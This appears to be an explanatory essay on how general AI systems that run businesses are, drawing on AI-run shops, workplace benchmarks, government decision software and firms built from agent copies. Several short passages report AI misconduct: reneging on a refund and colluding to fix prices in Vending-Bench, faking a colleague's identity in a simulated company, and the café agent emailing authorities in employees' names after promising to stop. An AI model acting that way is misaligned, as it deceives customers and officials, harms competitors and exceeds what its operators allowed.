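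By May the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, much of which it had spent on setting up. It had not recovered by November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café earned.

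| Business | Model | The agent's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | Stock, prices, suppliers, customers | Restocking, deliveries, approving purchases |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hiring, stock, prices, suppliers, taking payment | Greeting customers, filling shelves, advising Luna |
| Andon Café | Gemini | Hiring, permits, contracts, orders | Making and serving coffee, registration, tax |

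All three agents attempted nearly every kind of desk work in a small business, but they were unreliable at it, and some of their worst failures were at easy tasks. Getting an outdoor-seating permit is harder for most people than noticing that a café has no stove. Under Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' metric, a system that succeeds at hard tasks and fails at easy ones is less general than the range of tasks it attempts suggests.

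### A year of vending machines

A real shop can fail because of a bad location or little public interest, so simulations are better for comparing models. Andon's Vending-Bench gives an agent a simulated vending-machine business to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

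TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that GPT-5.2 earned $3,591, Gemini 3 earned $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Claude earned about 13% of that. The estimate doesn't come from a person playing, so the true gap could be smaller.

Claude earned part of its money by behaving badly. It promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay. When several models ran competing machines, it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes newer models doing much the same in a later competition. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average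 balance, $11,182, but this doesn't show how much it improved on Opus 4.6, because a market with competitors is a different test.

Vending-Bench mainly tests whether an agent can stay sensible for a long time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the café's strange orders on old orders dropping out of Mona's context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. That could explain a second order of gloves but not the eggs. In the original Vending-Bench, agents' breakdowns also had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone probably won't fix this.

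### A simulated software company

TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in December 2024, tests a wider range of office work. It is an imitation software company with its own file storage, project tracker and chat system, and language models play the colleagues. An agent gets one of 175 tasks, such as arranging a meeting or preparing a tax form, and has to find the right files and ask the right people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, completed 42 of the tasks, or 24%:

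| Department | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Project management | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Software engineering | 21 of 69 (30%) |
| Human resources | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Data science | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Finance | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Administration | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Other | 1 of 8 (13%) |

Most people would find the administrative work easier than the programming. The researchers suggest that models do better at programming because public code and coding tests are plentiful, while companies keep their administrative records private. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of the tasks. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of which work was lagging than of what current systems can do.

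### Forty-four occupations and 240 freelance jobs

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, measures breadth more directly. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses, operations managers, police supervisors and social workers. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared each AI result with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

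In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI designed the test, and the later scores are for its own models, but such a large rise across so many occupations is still good evidence that general models have become broadly useful for desk work.

GDPval makes management look easier than it is because each task comes with instructions and the necessary files. A person has already noticed that something needs doing and worked out what the finished result should look like. An agent might write a very good staff rota when asked, but overlook the need for one otherwise, as Luna did for opening day.

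The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 entire freelance projects, including architecture, video editing, game development and data analysis. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the current rate is probably higher.

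In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems matched experts on nearly half of one set of professional tasks but on almost none of a set of freelance projects. The freelance projects were longer, and many needed drawings, sound or 3D models, often with several files that had to fit together. Common failures included files that wouldn't open, missing parts and poor quality.

### Length is not breadth

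METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *k* controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

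METR's latest reasonably robust value is about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives only "at least 16 hours", because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of any job. Suppose one system can write database software for a week but can do nothing else, and another can do five-minute tasks in 44 occupations. The second is far more general, despite its much shorter horizon. In 2025, METR found that horizons for operating ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. A managing system needs to do long tasks and many kinds of work, and a forecaster can't tell from the time horizon alone how many kinds a system can do.

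The horizon is also different from how long an agent runs. Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year, but most of it consists of short tasks, such as paying a fee or ordering crisps, that a person could do in a few minutes each. The benchmark is hard because early mistakes affect everything afterwards.

### Software that decides for governments

Governments already let software affect very large decisions, but nearly all of it is narrow. Three well-known systems each did one job:

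- Risk scoring: the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications, without being told why the model had picked them. Amnesty International found that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.
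- Benefit checks: Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared people's benefit claims with their tax records and demanded money back. From 2016 it did this largely without any official checking the result.
- Scheduling: in 2017, researchers at MIT wrote a program that planned Boston's school bus routes in about half an hour, and the city took some 50 buses off the road. The researchers also worked out new school starting times, but the city dropped that plan after parents protested.

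Robodebt's central calculation was a single division of a person's annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly claimed unemployment benefit for the second half. They earned A$26,000 that year, so the software assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the ones in which they earned nothing. It then treated their benefit as an overpayment. The government eventually repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion of debts.

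Like the interest-rate formula, this software had great authority and almost no generality. A more general system might have taken into account that people lose jobs. An official would have done so too, but the government had removed officials from the process to save money. The third condition of the forecast clearly fails in this case, because the managing system was not general enough for its job.

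Governments mostly use general models for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. These systems can discuss any policy, but ministers make and sign the decisions.

Albania has an AI minister in title only. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public tenders, and said it would make them free of corruption. Diella, which uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft, had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's constitution does not let software be a minister, and the decree that created the role made Rama responsible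 for Diella's creation and operation.

| System | Breadth | What it does | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | One score | Chooses applications for review | Tax officials |
| Robodebt | One calculation | Raised debts | The government, often with no official checking |
| Boston's bus program | One kind of plan | Draws up routes | The school district |
| Kristersson's chatbots | Very wide | Offer second opinions | The prime minister |
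| Diella | Wide model, narrow duties | Helps with documents, with a planned role in tenders | The prime minister |

So far, governments have mostly used narrow systems to make decisions and general systems to give advice, whereas the forecast is that general managing systems will have the authority to decide.

### Where the generality lies

A managing system's generality may come from a single model, a group of specialised agents, or the people around them. In each shop, most of the breadth came from one general model. Claudius, Luna and Mona each used a model that could also have written an essay, and their builders gave it tools and instructions. Clothius shows that dividing the work can help, as Drexler expected of AI services. But Anthropic made Clothius a specialist by giving it a narrower job and special tools, without building a narrower model.

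*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input. In practice, people stacked the shelves and noticed that a contract for onions was illegal. They also took the chief executive's job back from an employee called Mihir after Claudius, the agent, announced that Mihir had been elected to it.

Mona depended on people for tasks that required BankID, Sweden's digital identity system, which it couldn't use. It had to ask Andon's staff for help with tasks such as registering the business and filing taxes. To avoid BankID, it preferred suppliers that didn't ask for it and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. While applying for an alcohol licence, it also emailed the authorities in an employee's name, promised to stop, and then did it again in another employee's name.

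We can test where the generality lies by imagining the system without one of its parts. Claudius would have sold fewer hats without Clothius, but without the people, the office shop would have run out of stock within days and the café could not have opened. None of these businesses had to plan anything as complicated as Brooks's dialysis ward. A larger organisation would have more exceptions for people to handle, but also more staff to handle them.

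In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company without human help, as a research preview with a waiting list. If many different businesses use it, their results should be much better evidence of generality than those from three shops that mostly attracted curious visitors and reporters.

### Firms made of copies

Some people expect AI to manage firms better than humans do even if no single AI is much cleverer than a good executive. Their argument is about what software can do that people can't:

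1. A human firm can't copy its best employee. An AI firm can copy an agent, including whatever it has learned, as often as it can pay for the computing.
2. People pass on what they know slowly and incompletely. Copies can pool what they learn, either in shared notes or by training the next version on all their experience.
3. A human chief executive can read only a small part of what happens in a large company. Many copies of an AI executive could read all of it and make decisions consistently.
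4. So an AI firm could grow without losing its best people's judgement, and successful firms could be copied whole.

Pooling knowledge would also make the system more general. If one copy learns about leases, a second about payroll and a third about food safety, and the next version learns from all of them, every later copy knows about all three subjects. The shops have done very little of this so far. Their agents learn mainly by writing notes, and Claudius often failed to learn even from its own mistakes.

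Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains why AI could concentrate the economy. AI is useful for many kinds of mental work, and a company can sell it worldwide without relocating, so a few firms could end up controlling much of the world's mental labour. Carvalho considers the worst version of this unlikely but worth attention.

Computing costs limit the benefits of copying agents. Suppose $1,000 pays for 100 hours of an agent's work. A firm can use one agent for 100 hours or ten copies for 10 hours each. The ten copies finish sooner, but if each spends 2 of its 10 hours reading the others' messages, the firm gets only 80 hours of useful work. Where speed matters little, one agent is cheaper, though the café's sales often didn't cover the cost of even one manager. Supporters reply that copies with the same goals would need less supervision than people do, and that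 computing will become more plentiful.

Copies also make the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% will get past both, but if the second is a copy that misses exactly the same errors as the first, 10% will. Seymour Cash was supposed to restrain Claudius but approved most of its requests. A firm with a thousand copies as managers would be consistent, but a single bad idea could reach every branch on the same day. The firm could reduce this risk by using models from different companies, but its managers would then no longer be copies, and merging what they had learned would be harder.

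Copying what one system learns to others doesn't by itself give managing systems an advantage in generality, because servant robots could do it too. A company with 50,000 household robots could collect what each learns about opening cupboards and train all of them on it, making every robot more general. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle in homes than in offices, though, and a new skill might not transfer to a robot with different hands.

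Copying a system also leaves open who is responsible when something goes wrong. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if one of the café's customers got food poisoning. Neither Mona nor its copies could pay compensation or lose a licence. Owners, insurers and courts will therefore probably want a person to approve the more serious decisions, and that person will need to understand enough of the business to know when to refuse.
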